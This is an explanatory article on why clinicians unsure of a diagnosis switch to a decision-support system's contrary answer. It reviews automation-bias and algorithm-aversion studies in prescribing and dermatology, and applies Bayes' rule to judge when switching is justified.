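# Why doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis follow an algorithm that disagrees with them

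## Algorithmic advice, disagreement and automation bias

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment. Older systems apply rules that people wrote, and they have done most to make prescribing safer. Newer ones learn from examples, and many classify images such as skin photographs, eye scans and chest X-rays. The clinician usually makes the final decision, so they have to choose between the two answers when the system's differs from the one they had already reached.

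Suppose a general practitioner (GP) examines a dark mole on a patient's back and thinks it is benign, putting the chance at 55 in 100. She photographs it, and the practice's software labels it "malignant". Her initial diagnosis is "benign", the answer she gives before seeing any advice. This is a disagreement case because the software's label differs from her initial diagnosis. If she changes her answer to "malignant", she has made a switch. Her confidence is 55 in 100, and if her calibration is good, about 55 of every 100 moles she rates that way will turn out to be benign.

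*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) discusses a comparison in which an image classifier and expert dermatologists both had trouble telling benign from malignant growths of the pigment cells. The dermatologists leaned towards "malignant" out of caution. The classifier had learned from photographs of lesions that clinic doctors had chosen to biopsy, and Challen and colleagues expected it to do less well in the general population, where lesions look different and patients carry different risks. A GP's patients are closer to the general population, so the software may well be wrong about this mole. A doctor who is only slightly more than 50% sure of the diagnosis may well be wrong too.

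### The four possible results

A clinician can be right or wrong before seeing advice and right or wrong afterwards, which gives four possible outcomes. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reports figures for all four. In the experiment, 26 British GPs each worked through 20 written prescribing scenarios. For each scenario, they chose a prescription, saw advice from a simulated decision support system, and chose again. The advice was right in 70% of the scenarios and wrong in 30%.

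| Before and after the advice | Name | In the case of the mole | Share of the 520 answers in Goddard's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | Correct answer kept | It is benign and the GP keeps "benign" | 45.2% |
| Wrong to right | Helpful switch | It is malignant and the GP changes to "malignant" | 13.1% |
| Right to wrong | Harmful switch | It is benign and the GP changes to "malignant" | 5.2% |
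| Wrong to wrong | Error remains | It is malignant and the GP keeps "benign" | 36.5% |

Goddard reports the helpful and harmful switches directly. The other two shares can be found by subtraction, using the GPs' accuracy, which rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The table includes all 520 answers, even those where the advice matched what the GP had already written. A mole has only two possible diagnoses, so when the doctor and the software disagree, one of them must be right. A prescription has many possible answers, so a GP can switch from one wrong drug to another.

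Some papers call a harmful switch a "negative consultation". It is one form of over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as the GP does if the mole is malignant and she sticks with "benign".

The GPs made harmful switches in 27 of the 520 answers (5.2%), but such a switch was possible only when a correct initial prescription was followed by wrong advice. The GPs were initially right about half the time and the advice was wrong 30% of the time, so about 79 answers would have met both conditions if the GPs were equally accurate whichever advice came next. By this rough estimate, they gave up about a third of the correct prescriptions that were followed by wrong advice. The numbers are small, and Goddard warns that there were few harmful switches to analyse.

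### From the cockpit to the clinic

Accepting automated advice instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself is usually called automation bias. The idea comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, were already using the term for pilots whose flight computers flew the aircraft, diagnosed malfunctions and recommended responses. In a further study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern, screen-based cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. They described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. In one experiment, pilots received false alerts with an instruction to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the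 power to idle.

Soon afterwards, an experiment compared 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with the flight instruments alone (Aviation Today, 2000). The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that the students without the aid did better. According to Goddard, the students with the aid knew that it could fail and still often followed it when it was wrong.

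This research distinguished two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. Both occur in medicine. When software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram marks healthy tissue, a radiologist may recall the patient because of it, and when the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist may miss it too. Which error is more common varies between studies. Skitka's group found more commission than omission errors in two studies, while a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, which Goddard also reviews, found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors.

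A disagreement case can test only for errors of commission, in which a doctor follows wrong advice. The GP examining the mole has an answer, the software has produced a different one, and she may wrongly adopt it. If the software had failed to flag the mole, she would have had nothing to disagree with. The distinction is not entirely clear, because Goddard's glossary also counts following a false "all clear" as omission. But a doctor who drops a correct suspicion of cancer after reading "benign" on the screen has followed wrong advice that she could see and reject, so for the purpose of studying switches, her error belongs with commission.

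Automation complacency, which is often confused with automation bias, means monitoring a system too little because the user takes it to be reliable, typically while other tasks compete for attention. Challen and colleagues say that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when their shift is ending. A complacent GP would hardly look at the output, whereas a GP who is unsure because the algorithm disagrees has looked at it and is giving it weight, perhaps too much. Distraction cannot fully explain automation bias, because Lyell and Coiera's (2017) review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found it among people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis, where it was difficult to verify the advice against the patient's data or another source.

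Medical researchers discovered partly by accident that software could lead doctors to abandon correct diagnoses. In 1999 Friedman and colleagues were testing whether two diagnostic programs, Quick Medical Reference and Iliad, improved doctors' lists of possible diagnoses. The programs helped in 12% of cases, in which doctors listed the correct diagnosis only after using them. But in 6% of cases, according to Goddard, doctors dropped a correct diagnosis in favour of the program's wrong one. Average accuracy alone would have shown a gain of six points and hidden the cases in which the software made doctors less accurate.

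### Two ways to run the experiment

In Friedman's and Goddard's studies, clinicians answered, saw the advice, and answered again. In the other common design, clinicians see the advice from the start, and researchers compare them with a group who work without it.

Researchers can observe a doctor switching answers only if the doctor answers both before and after seeing the advice. Goddard describes an experiment by Hillson and colleagues (1995) that compared separate groups instead. Doctors read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and half of them also received a computer-generated report. Where the report was wrong, the matching error appeared in 55 of 63 responses (87%) from doctors who had seen it and 40 of 57 (70%) from doctors who had not. The report plausibly accounts for the difference, but nobody can tell which doctors it misled, because most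 would have made the mistake anyway. For this reason Goddard calls the negative consultation, in which a doctor changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, the clearest measure of automation bias.

Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the advice also has weaknesses. Writing down an answer makes a doctor do thinking that she might skip on a busy day, and she may then be more reluctant to change her answer. Some people also change their minds simply because they are asked twice, so a careful study needs a group that answers twice with no advice in between. Showing the advice from the start is closer to much ordinary practice, since many electrocardiogram machines print their interpretation on the trace itself. The two designs measure different things, so their results should not be averaged.

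### The review of 74 studies

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review, is the standard summary of the older evidence. Goddard's thesis describes the review in more detail. The search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 remained after screening. About 30 of those came from healthcare and slightly fewer from aviation.

Only four studies were similar enough to pool. Three concerned electrocardiograms, and in the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders. People with wrong computer output were 26% more likely to make the wrong decision than people without it (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is a relative increase; in the combined raw counts, 54% of decisions were wrong with the faulty output and 42% without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

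Even that estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. The study of nurses compared two forms of medication order, which is quite different from a doctor receiving a diagnosis. One of the electrocardiogram studies contributed 360 readings by 30 physicians to the pooled data. Readings by the same physician tend to be similar, so treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

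In four further studies, clinicians answered before and after using a computer. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% (Friedman's study) to 11% of cases. In Westbrook and colleagues' study (2005), clinicians went from 29% to 50% correct with the system's help, but still made such harmful switches in 7% of cases. Goddard left these four studies out of the pooled estimate because they mostly reported the switches in passing and had no control for them.

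The review found many possible causes of over-reliance but few settled answers. People relied more on the system when they trusted it more and, in several studies, when they were less sure of their own judgement. People inexperienced at the task tended to over-rely on the system more, but they also gained the most from good advice. Long familiarity with a particular system could make people monitor it less closely. People generally relied more on the software when their workload was heavier, though in one study they inspected the data more closely when cases were harder. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice displayed prominently on the screen, even when it was wrong. In another, the position of the advice made no difference to complacency. Personality and decision-making habits also mattered.

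The studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images disagreed just as much. In four of them, inaccurate marks made readers worse both at finding disease and at clearing healthy patients. In another four, readers found more disease but also raised more false alarms. Some studies found no automation bias. Moberg and colleagues (2001) attributed this to the software placing false marks where human readers would not have, which made the marks easy to dismiss. This suggests that wrong advice is most dangerous when it resembles a mistake the doctor might have made alone.

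Lyell and Coiera later called the literature fragmented and noted that few studies had tested statistically for automation bias against a control condition. In the most recent broad assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that automation bias occurs in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and say that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. In the report's main new experiment, 2,784 participants corrected AI suggestions in a labelling task. They left more errors uncorrected when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The sample was large, but the task put no patient at risk. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers have little access to records of real use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a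 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that the fluent prose of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, strengthens the bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Algorithm aversion

People also err in the opposite direction, rejecting advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. People often forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, even when the algorithm makes fewer of them. In some experiments, however, people prefer the algorithm's advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm appreciation.

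Aversion to algorithms is only one of several causes of under-reliance. Goddard notes that clinicians routinely switch off or ignore alarms on monitoring devices, for reasons that include unsuitable content and interruptions to their work. A doctor who ignores alerts after seeing dozens of irrelevant ones may have no aversion to algorithms, but she will still miss the alert that is right. When Goddard wrote, researchers had studied clinicians who would not use decision support far more than those who followed it too readily.

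Her own experiment shows why both errors need counting. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the GPs received correct advice after a wrong initial prescription about 181 times, and they switched to the correct one 68 times, or less than 40% of the time. When their initial prescription was correct and the advice was wrong, they switched about a third of the time. If those estimates are anywhere near right, the GPs had trouble telling the software's good advice from its bad, rather than being especially trusting or suspicious of it.

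## How doubt about the first diagnosis affects switching

The GPs in Goddard's experiment had trouble telling good advice from bad, and they tended to change the prescriptions they had been least sure of. Dermatologists showed the same tendency in an earlier experiment.

Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, showed 25 images of skin lesions to 52 volunteer dermatologists. The dermatologists rated how malignant each lesion looked and said whether to cut it out. They then saw a decision support system's rating and recommendation and could revise their own. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer 24% of the time (86 of 357 cases, according to Goddard). They were significantly less likely to follow the system when they were confident. Dreiseitl and Binder did not find that the dermatologists accepted advice to cut out a lesion more readily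 than advice to leave it.

Dreiseitl and Binder inferred doctors' confidence from their ratings, counting a rating near either end of the scale as confident and one near the middle as unsure. Küper (2025) adopted this method in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. A dermatologist who rates a lesion 55 out of 100 can change diagnosis by moving six points, while one who rates it 95 has to move almost half the scale. Some of the link between doubt and switching may therefore come from this way of measuring confidence. According to Goddard, Dreiseitl and Binder also did not record how accurate the system was, so nobody can tell which of the 86 switches were helpful and which were harmful.

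### The prescribing experiment in detail

Goddard asked the GPs directly how confident they were in each prescription they wrote, on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). The GPs could take the diagnosis in each scenario as correct, so any doubt they had was about the treatment. Ten of the 20 scenarios were hard and ten were of medium difficulty, and three in each set came with wrong advice.

Among the 24 GPs who changed at least one prescription, average confidence before the advice was 3.76 for the answers they switched and 4.5 for those they kept. The difference of about three quarters of a point is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0005). An average of 3.76 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so these doctors had some idea what to prescribe. Some GPs wrote afterwards that they had followed the advice when they were unsure. Four called the simulator unreliable,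 yet each had changed between two and four prescriptions.

The GPs switched 117 times in all, or in 22.5% of the 520 answers. Besides the 68 helpful and 27 harmful switches, there were 22 in which a GP replaced one correct prescription with another, or one wrong prescription with another. The 27 harmful switches look rare or common depending on what one divides them by:

| Harmful switches as a share of | Number of answers | Share |
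|---|---|---|
| All answers | 520 | 5.2% |
| Answers followed by wrong advice | 156 | 17.3% |
| All switches | 117 | 23.1% |
| Correct first answers followed by wrong advice | about 79 (estimate) | about 34% |

The 5.2% measures how much harm the advice did across the whole session, but it would fall if the software were more accurate, even if the GPs were just as easily misled. The 17.3% avoids this problem because it is based only on cases where the advice was wrong. Goddard describes it as the share of wrong advice that the GPs followed, but it is probably too low for that, because the 27 cases would leave out any GP who switched from one wrong prescription to the wrong drug on the screen. The earlier estimate, in the last row, comes closest to measuring how easily wrong advice led GPs to abandon a correct answer.

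The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between experiments. Goddard says that her 22.5%, a share of all answers, compares well with the dermatologists' 24%, which is a share of disagreement cases only. If every dermatologist rated every image, they gave 1,300 answers and switched in fewer than 7% of them. By the earlier rough arithmetic, there were about 260 cases in which either the GP's first prescription or the advice was correct, but not both. The GPs made a helpful or harmful switch in 95 of those cases, or about 37%. By that estimate, the GPs were more willing to switch than the dermatologists.

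Goddard then compared the GPs with one another, grouping them by how much they trusted the simulator and by their average confidence. Those with high trust and low confidence switched most, and those with low trust and high confidence switched least. However, only trust had a statistically significant effect on the number of switches. Less confident GPs switched more, as expected, but the difference was not significant.

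This does not contradict the gap between 3.76 and 4.5, which concerns which of their own answers GPs give up. The later test compared GPs with one another to see whether those with lower average confidence switched more. People use rating scales differently, so one GP may choose 4 and another 5 when they are equally unsure. The test also had little statistical power, because Goddard had planned for 72 participants and recruited 26.

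The result for trust also has a weakness, because the GPs rated the simulator after finishing the scenarios and their switching may have affected their trust. A GP who had taken a lot of the simulator's advice had reason to rate it well. The GPs had also rated their trust in decision support in general before the experiment, and that rating did not predict how often they switched.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

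The usual explanation for these results comes from research on people who operate automated machinery. Lee and Moray (1992) studied how operators responded to system faults when they could choose between manual and automatic control. They proposed that the choice depends on operators' trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in controlling the system by hand.

In the simplest account, doctors rely on whichever they rate more highly, their own judgment or the algorithm's. A GP who is 55% sure that a mole is benign adopts the software's answer if she thinks it is right 80% of the time, but keeps her own if she thinks it is right half the time. A colleague who also rates the software at 80% but is 90% sure of his own diagnosis overrules it. On this account, a doctor can switch because of doubt without being gullible or lazy, though whether she should switch depends on how accurate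 she and the software actually are.

The account does not fit doctors exactly. An operator chooses whether to do a job or leave it to the machine, while a doctor who disagrees with an algorithm has already made a diagnosis and is choosing between two answers. Lee and Moray focused on confidence in one's own ability, whereas most of the medical experiments measure confidence in a single answer. A doctor may think highly of her own judgement and still be unsure about one mole. The account also leaves out other reasons to agree with software, such as fear of legal blame for overruling it.

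Goddard concluded that her results did not support a trade-off between trust and confidence. They fail to support it mainly because confidence had no clear effect of its own when she compared GPs. Her conclusion also rested partly on the lack of an interaction, since low confidence raised switching by about the same amount whether trust was high or low. But people can weigh trust against confidence without an interaction appearing, because each can have its own effect on switching.

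Küper tested the same idea on 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through the German professional association. They judged 24 images by placing a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI system's position on the same scale, and could then move their own. They knew that the system was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images. Küper measured how far they moved with a common statistic called the weight of advice:

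weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The average was about 0.1, so a typical dermatologist who started at 30 and saw advice of 80 would have moved to about 35.

Dermatologists who trusted the system more moved further towards its advice, and trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation between them. (The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in helpful switches, but the test statistic printed beside that figure implies about 6%.) Küper, like Goddard, found that confidence did not alter the effect of trust. But confident dermatologists gave the advice less weight and were better at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The idea that doctors weigh trust against confidence fits these results better than it fits those of the prescribing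 experiment, but only loosely, because the dermatologists also rated their trust after using the system, and trust explained little of what they did.

In an experiment on advice in general, which Goddard cites, Gino and Moore (2007) found that task difficulty significantly affected how people used advice, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. The usual reasoning is that people look for a shortcut when a task is hard, and use somebody else's answer as one. If so, a doctor with a hard case might rely on an algorithm in much the same way as on a textbook or a colleague, whether or not they particularly trust machines.

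### Doubt, difficulty and second thoughts

In these explanations, doubt causes switching, but the experiments mainly show that the two occur together. Hard cases could produce both. In the prescribing experiment, the GPs were less confident and less accurate in the hard scenarios than in the medium ones. A GP who is unsure of a hard case is more likely to be wrong, and when she is wrong, the advice is more likely to differ from her answer and to look better. She would then switch more often on hard cases even if her doubt had no influence on her.

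The evidence that difficulty increased switching is weak. The GPs switched somewhat more in the hard scenarios, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06), and harmful switches were no more common there. Goddard suggests that confidence may link difficulty to reliance on advice. She also points out that some apparent automation bias may only reflect a lack of knowledge. For example, a doctor who doesn't know the treatment for a rare disease may take the software's answer because she has none of her own.

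Difficult images can also make wrong advice look more influential than it is. Küper chose the five images with wrong advice at random, but before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right 51% of the time on those images and 67% of the time on the others. Some of the difference in how they responded to right and wrong advice may therefore come from the images.

Another objection is that people who are asked twice may change their answers even without advice. Friedman and colleagues, whom Goddard quotes, called this the second-look effect. It occurs because people have had more time to think by the second attempt and may remember something relevant. To limit the effect, Goddard did not let the GPs reread the case once they had seen the advice. They could still think about it, though, and she accepts that some harmful switches may have been "purely down to uncertainty". She could not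 tell how many, because none of her GPs answered twice without advice.

The objection that doctors might change their answers even without the advice is strongest for doctors who are unsure. A doctor who is 55% sure that a mole is benign could change her answer because of a passing thought, while one who is 95% sure would probably give the same answer each time she was asked. If a researcher shows both doctors advice that disagrees with them and then asks again, the first will switch more often, even if neither reads the advice.

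Doctors change uncertain diagnoses even without help from software. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with family doctors in England. The doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Some then saw a list of possible diagnoses before learning more about the patient and giving a final diagnosis. The list offered many possibilities without recommending one, so it was weaker and less direct than the advice in the other studies.

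In the first experiment, 194 doctors each diagnosed two patients, one with the list and one without. The new information was ambiguous. The doctors changed their diagnosis 46.9% of the time without the list and 50% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 248 doctors could ask for up to seven further facts, chosen by the researchers because they were weak evidence either way. The doctors changed their diagnosis 19% of the time without the list and 15% with it, which was also not a significant difference. These figures slightly overstate switching, since Kourtidis and colleagues counted adding a second diagnosis as a change. Even so, doctors changed nearly one diagnosis in five with no advice and almost no informative new evidence.

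In all three experiments, doctors who were more certain of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it. In the second, each extra point of certainty multiplied the odds of a change by 0.68. If a doctor at 5 out of 10 had a 20% chance of changing her diagnosis, a doctor at 8 would have a chance of about 7%. The effect was weaker in the first experiment (0.80 per point) and slightly stronger in the third (about 0.63). Doctors who were more certain also asked for less information and rated neutral facts as stronger support for their own diagnosis. Certainty can therefore lead doctors to keep a wrong diagnosis as well as a right one. But certainty predicted change whether or not the doctors saw suggestions, so a link between doubt and switching does not by itself show that doubt makes doctors defer to software.

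Cases in which the software agrees with the doctor offer a partial check, since a doctor whose answers are merely unstable should sometimes switch there too, and doctors almost never do. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (2020) reports on 12 dermatologists who sorted images into melanomas and ordinary moles, first alone and then with a classifier. They switched 46% of the time when they were wrong and the classifier was right, but only about 1% of the time when both were wrong and so had given the same answer. Küper found a similar pattern. Dermatologists moved from right to wrong or the reverse in only 9 of the 3,399 cases in which they and the AI system were both right or both wrong.

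This makes it unlikely that second thoughts alone explain the switching, but a doctor who sees her own answer on the screen may stop thinking about it. In the third experiment by Kourtidis and colleagues, doctors changed their diagnosis 9.4% of the time when the list included the most likely diagnosis, which was the one they had given, 18.9% when the researchers had removed it, and 18% when there was no list. Agreement may therefore prevent changes that doctors would otherwise have made. The cases in which doctor and software agree are probably also easier.

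The direction of the switches is better evidence that advice matters. Goddard's software assigned the wrong advice to scenarios at random, within the limits of her design. The GPs were more likely to switch to a correct prescription after correct advice and to a wrong one after wrong advice. If they had only been having second thoughts, their new answers should have been about equally good whichever advice they saw. There are also so many possible prescriptions that a GP is unlikely to arrive at the drug on the screen by chance. The advice clearly changed some answers, but it is harder to establish whether it did so because the GPs were in doubt.

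A control group could show whether the advice influences unsure doctors more or whether they just change their minds more often, even without it. All the doctors would answer the same cases twice, with the same time and the same access to the patient's details, but only half, chosen at random, would see contrary advice before their second answer. Researchers would then compare the two halves at each level of confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unsure doctors switched 30% of the time with the advice and 18% without it, while confident doctors switched 10% and 3% of the time. The advice would have added 12 percentage points among unsure doctors and 7 among confident ones, so it would have influenced the unsure doctors more. If it had added the same amount for unsure and confident doctors, doubt would still predict switching, but only because unsure doctors change their minds more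 often anyway.

That comparison still would not separate the effect of doubt from the effect of difficulty. To do that, researchers would have to change doctors' confidence while keeping the cases the same, for instance by giving some doctors encouraging or discouraging feedback on their earlier answers. Kourtidis and colleagues came closest to this when they hoped that the list of suggestions would make doctors less certain and so more willing to change their diagnoses. The list did not reliably lower doctors' certainty, so the idea remained untested.

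Goddard argues that her experiment still recorded a real effect, because in real practice, too, some switches probably come from uncertainty alone and others from the software's influence. That is a fair answer if the aim is to predict when doctors will switch, but it is less useful for preventing harmful switches, because the remedy depends on the cause. If doubt itself makes doctors defer, raising the confidence of a doctor who is right should protect her from wrong advice. If doctors switch because they know too little about hard cases, more confidence would leave them just as likely to be wrong and less likely to accept a correction.

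### Does experience protect against bad advice?

Experienced doctors might be expected to have fewer doubts and so switch less. The largest of these experiments with an image classifier, reported in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), supports part of this. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and trainees but also 38 general practitioners. The participants sorted images of pigmented lesions into seven categories, first alone and then with help from a classifier. When the classifier displayed a probability for each category, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

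Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from response time, adjusted for each person's usual speed, and treated quick answers as confident. Participants changed 14.7% of their confident answers and 37.5% of their unsure ones. However, a quick answer may also mean that the image was easy. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of its answers overall, compared with 14.7% for the experts, and tended to accept contrary advice even when confident.

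When the classifier disagreed with them, experts switched 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. Both estimates are rough because only 15 participants had more than ten years' experience, and the confidence intervals overlap (14.1% to 45.4% and 33.2% to 74.7%). The experts' accuracy rose by about 13 points on answers they were unsure of but did not improve on those they were confident about, because those were usually right already. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that an expert who is confident should ignore the classifier or not use it at all.

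The researchers also tested the effect of a wrong classifier by altering some of its output for 155 participants so that it favoured a random incorrect diagnosis. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 points with normal output to a loss of 6.3 points with the altered output. Every experience group did worse, including the experts. Because the wrong diagnoses were random, participants' second thoughts about their first diagnosis cannot easily explain the loss.

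In Küper's study, dermatologists with more years in the field trusted the AI system less and gave its advice less weight. They were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, but also less likely to accept a correction. Küper presents the finding that they were misled less often as contradicting Tschandl and colleagues, but both results can be true, because experts can be misled less often than beginners and still do worse when the classifier is wrong. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, too, the experts changed their answers less often than the least experienced group.

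The studies disagree about who gains from advice. Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced gained most, although the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18). Küper found no significant difference between experience levels. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience improved from 63.5% to 64.3%, and the rest from 64.1% to 65.2%. Küper's participants were all dermatologists, whereas the earlier study included general practitioners, and they made little use of the advice. Their average gain was about one percentage point, which left little room for one group to gain more than another.

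Experienced doctors also switched less in the two older experiments. The tendency was slight in Dreiseitl and Binder's and strong in Goddard's, where the correlation between years of practice and number of switches was −0.61. Greater confidence does not seem to be the reason, because GPs with more years of practice did not rate themselves as more confident. Their first prescriptions were not more accurate either. Goddard suggests that experience may raise a doctor's general belief in her own judgement without raising her confidence in particular answers. Some researchers claim that a chatbot misled senior doctors more easily than junior ones, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of software.

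Reluctance to switch helps a doctor only when her first diagnosis is right. Years of experience did not predict accuracy in Küper's study either, and the dermatologists there made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they were right and the AI system was wrong. But when they were wrong and the system was right, they accepted the correction in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Both numbers depend on the scoring, because Küper counted any answer from 41 to 60 on the slider as incorrect. On a malignant lesion, a move from 50 to 65 therefore counted as a helpful switch and a move from 65 to 55 as a harmful one. Even so, the dermatologists kept 1,245 answers scored as wrong after seeing correct advice, about 15 for every correct answer they abandoned.

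## When changing the diagnosis is justified

The dermatologists in Küper's study kept a wrong diagnosis far more often than they abandoned a correct one, but this does not show how well they chose, because a doctor has to choose before anyone knows which answer is correct. If she is barely sure of her diagnosis and the software is usually right, switching is sensible, even though it will sometimes replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether doctors switch too often or too seldom, using only what they could have known at the time.

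### Bayes' rule with two diagnoses

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this advice if the diagnosis is right ÷ chance of this advice if it is wrong)

The GP who is 55% sure that a mole is benign should change her diagnosis if the software labels it "malignant" and is 80% accurate on benign and malignant moles alike. Her initial odds that the mole is benign are 55 ÷ 45, or 1.22. The software labels 20% of benign moles and 80% of malignant moles "malignant", so that label multiplies her odds by 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. The result is odds of 0.31, which correspond to a 23% probability that the mole is benign.

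Her colleague is 90% sure that the mole is benign, which is odds of 9 to 1. The same advice reduces those odds to 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. He should become less sure but keep his diagnosis.

If *p* is the doctor's probability of being right and *a* is the system's accuracy, the odds that she is right after the system disagrees are *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)/*a*. These odds fall below 1 when *a* is larger than *p*, so she should then switch to the system's diagnosis. If she is 80% sure and the system is 80% accurate, the two diagnoses are equally likely.

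The rule identifies the more likely diagnosis, but a doctor should sometimes act on the less likely one. In the colleague's case, there is still a 31% chance that the mole is melanoma. If missing a disease is twice as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should act once the chance of disease passes one in three, which is slightly above 31%. But a missed melanoma can kill, while removing a harmless mole leaves a small scar, so missing the disease is surely much more than twice as bad here. The colleague would do well to have the mole removed even though he still believes it is benign. An experiment that records only his diagnosis would miss this effect of the advice.

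### What the rule takes for granted

The 80% has to be the system's accuracy on this kind of case. A classifier that learned from biopsied lesions, the kind Challen and colleagues worry about, may be less accurate on the moles that a GP sees. If it were right only 60% of the time on those moles, the GP who is 55% sure should still switch, but one who is 65% sure should not.

Accuracy is also easy to mistake for the chance that a particular warning is correct. Suppose that 10 moles in every 1,000 are malignant. Software that is 80% accurate on both malignant and benign moles would flag 8 of the 10 malignant ones and 198 of the 990 benign ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged moles would be malignant. The GP's calculation still holds if her 55% already accounts for how rare melanoma is among her patients. If she judged the mole by its appearance alone, that figure would be too low and she would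 change her diagnosis too easily.

Her confidence has to be well calibrated too. A doctor who says she is 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time on such cases will overrule a system that is 80% accurate when she ought to follow it. An underconfident doctor makes the opposite mistake and gives up diagnoses that were more likely to be right than the advice.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor and the software make mistakes independently, so that the software is equally accurate on the moles she gets right and the moles she gets wrong. This is probably not quite true, because an odd-looking mole can mislead both. Dropping the assumption would change the 23% but not which answer she should choose. If the GP is 55% sure about each of 100 moles, she can expect to get 55 right. If the software gets 80 right, it alone will be right on 25 more moles than she alone is, however many they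 both get right. Following it whenever they disagree would therefore give her 25 more correct answers. (The same subtraction works where there are many possible answers, as with Goddard's prescriptions, although both can then be wrong when they disagree.) The greater danger is that the software may be well below 80% accurate on the moles that doctors find hard, which a single accuracy figure for all cases would not show.

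People seem to respond to the two quantities in the rule. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which participants gave AI advice more weight when they believed it was more accurate and less weight when they were more confident in their own prior view. This does not show whether doctors give advice the right amount of weight.

### Twelve dermatologists measured against the rule

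The experiment in which 12 dermatologists sorted images into melanomas and ordinary moles tests the rule well, because they had nearly everything it requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) gave each dermatologist a different set of 100 images, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists diagnosed each image and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Later they saw the same images again, with their earlier answer and the classifier's diagnosis and confidence. They knew how many melanomas to expect and that the classifier was about 80% accurate. By the rule, they should have followed the classifier whenever it disagreed with them, unless they were at least roughly 80% sure of their own diagnosis.

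| Who was right at first | Share of images | How often the dermatologists then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55% | Almost never |
| Only the classifier | 27% | 46% |
| Only the dermatologist | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 8% | 1% |

The dermatologists were right on 65% of the images by themselves and 73.6% with the classifier. If they had always followed the classifier, they would have been right on 82%, so they achieved about half of that possible gain. A dermatologist who knew in every disagreement whether to believe their own diagnosis or the classifier's would have been right on 92%.

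Maron and colleagues credit the improvement partly to the classifier being right more often than wrong and partly to the dermatologists judging correctly when to trust it. The first explanation accounts for most of the improvement. The dermatologists switched in 43% of disagreements. If they had switched in the same number of disagreements chosen at random, their accuracy would still have risen to about 72%, because the classifier was right in nearly three disagreements out of four. Their judgement about when to switch added little more than one percentage point.

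When dermatologists disagreed with the classifier, they were almost as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers. Their confidence averaged 63.2% when they were right and 60.8% when they were wrong (Maron and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages). The classifier's confidence was far more informative, averaging 65.4% when it was right and 32.9% when it was wrong. None of these percentages is a probability of being correct. A dermatologist who rated an answer 0 was "very uncertain", which with two possible diagnoses means about a 50% chance of being right. The ratings therefore cannot show whether the dermatologists were overconfident.

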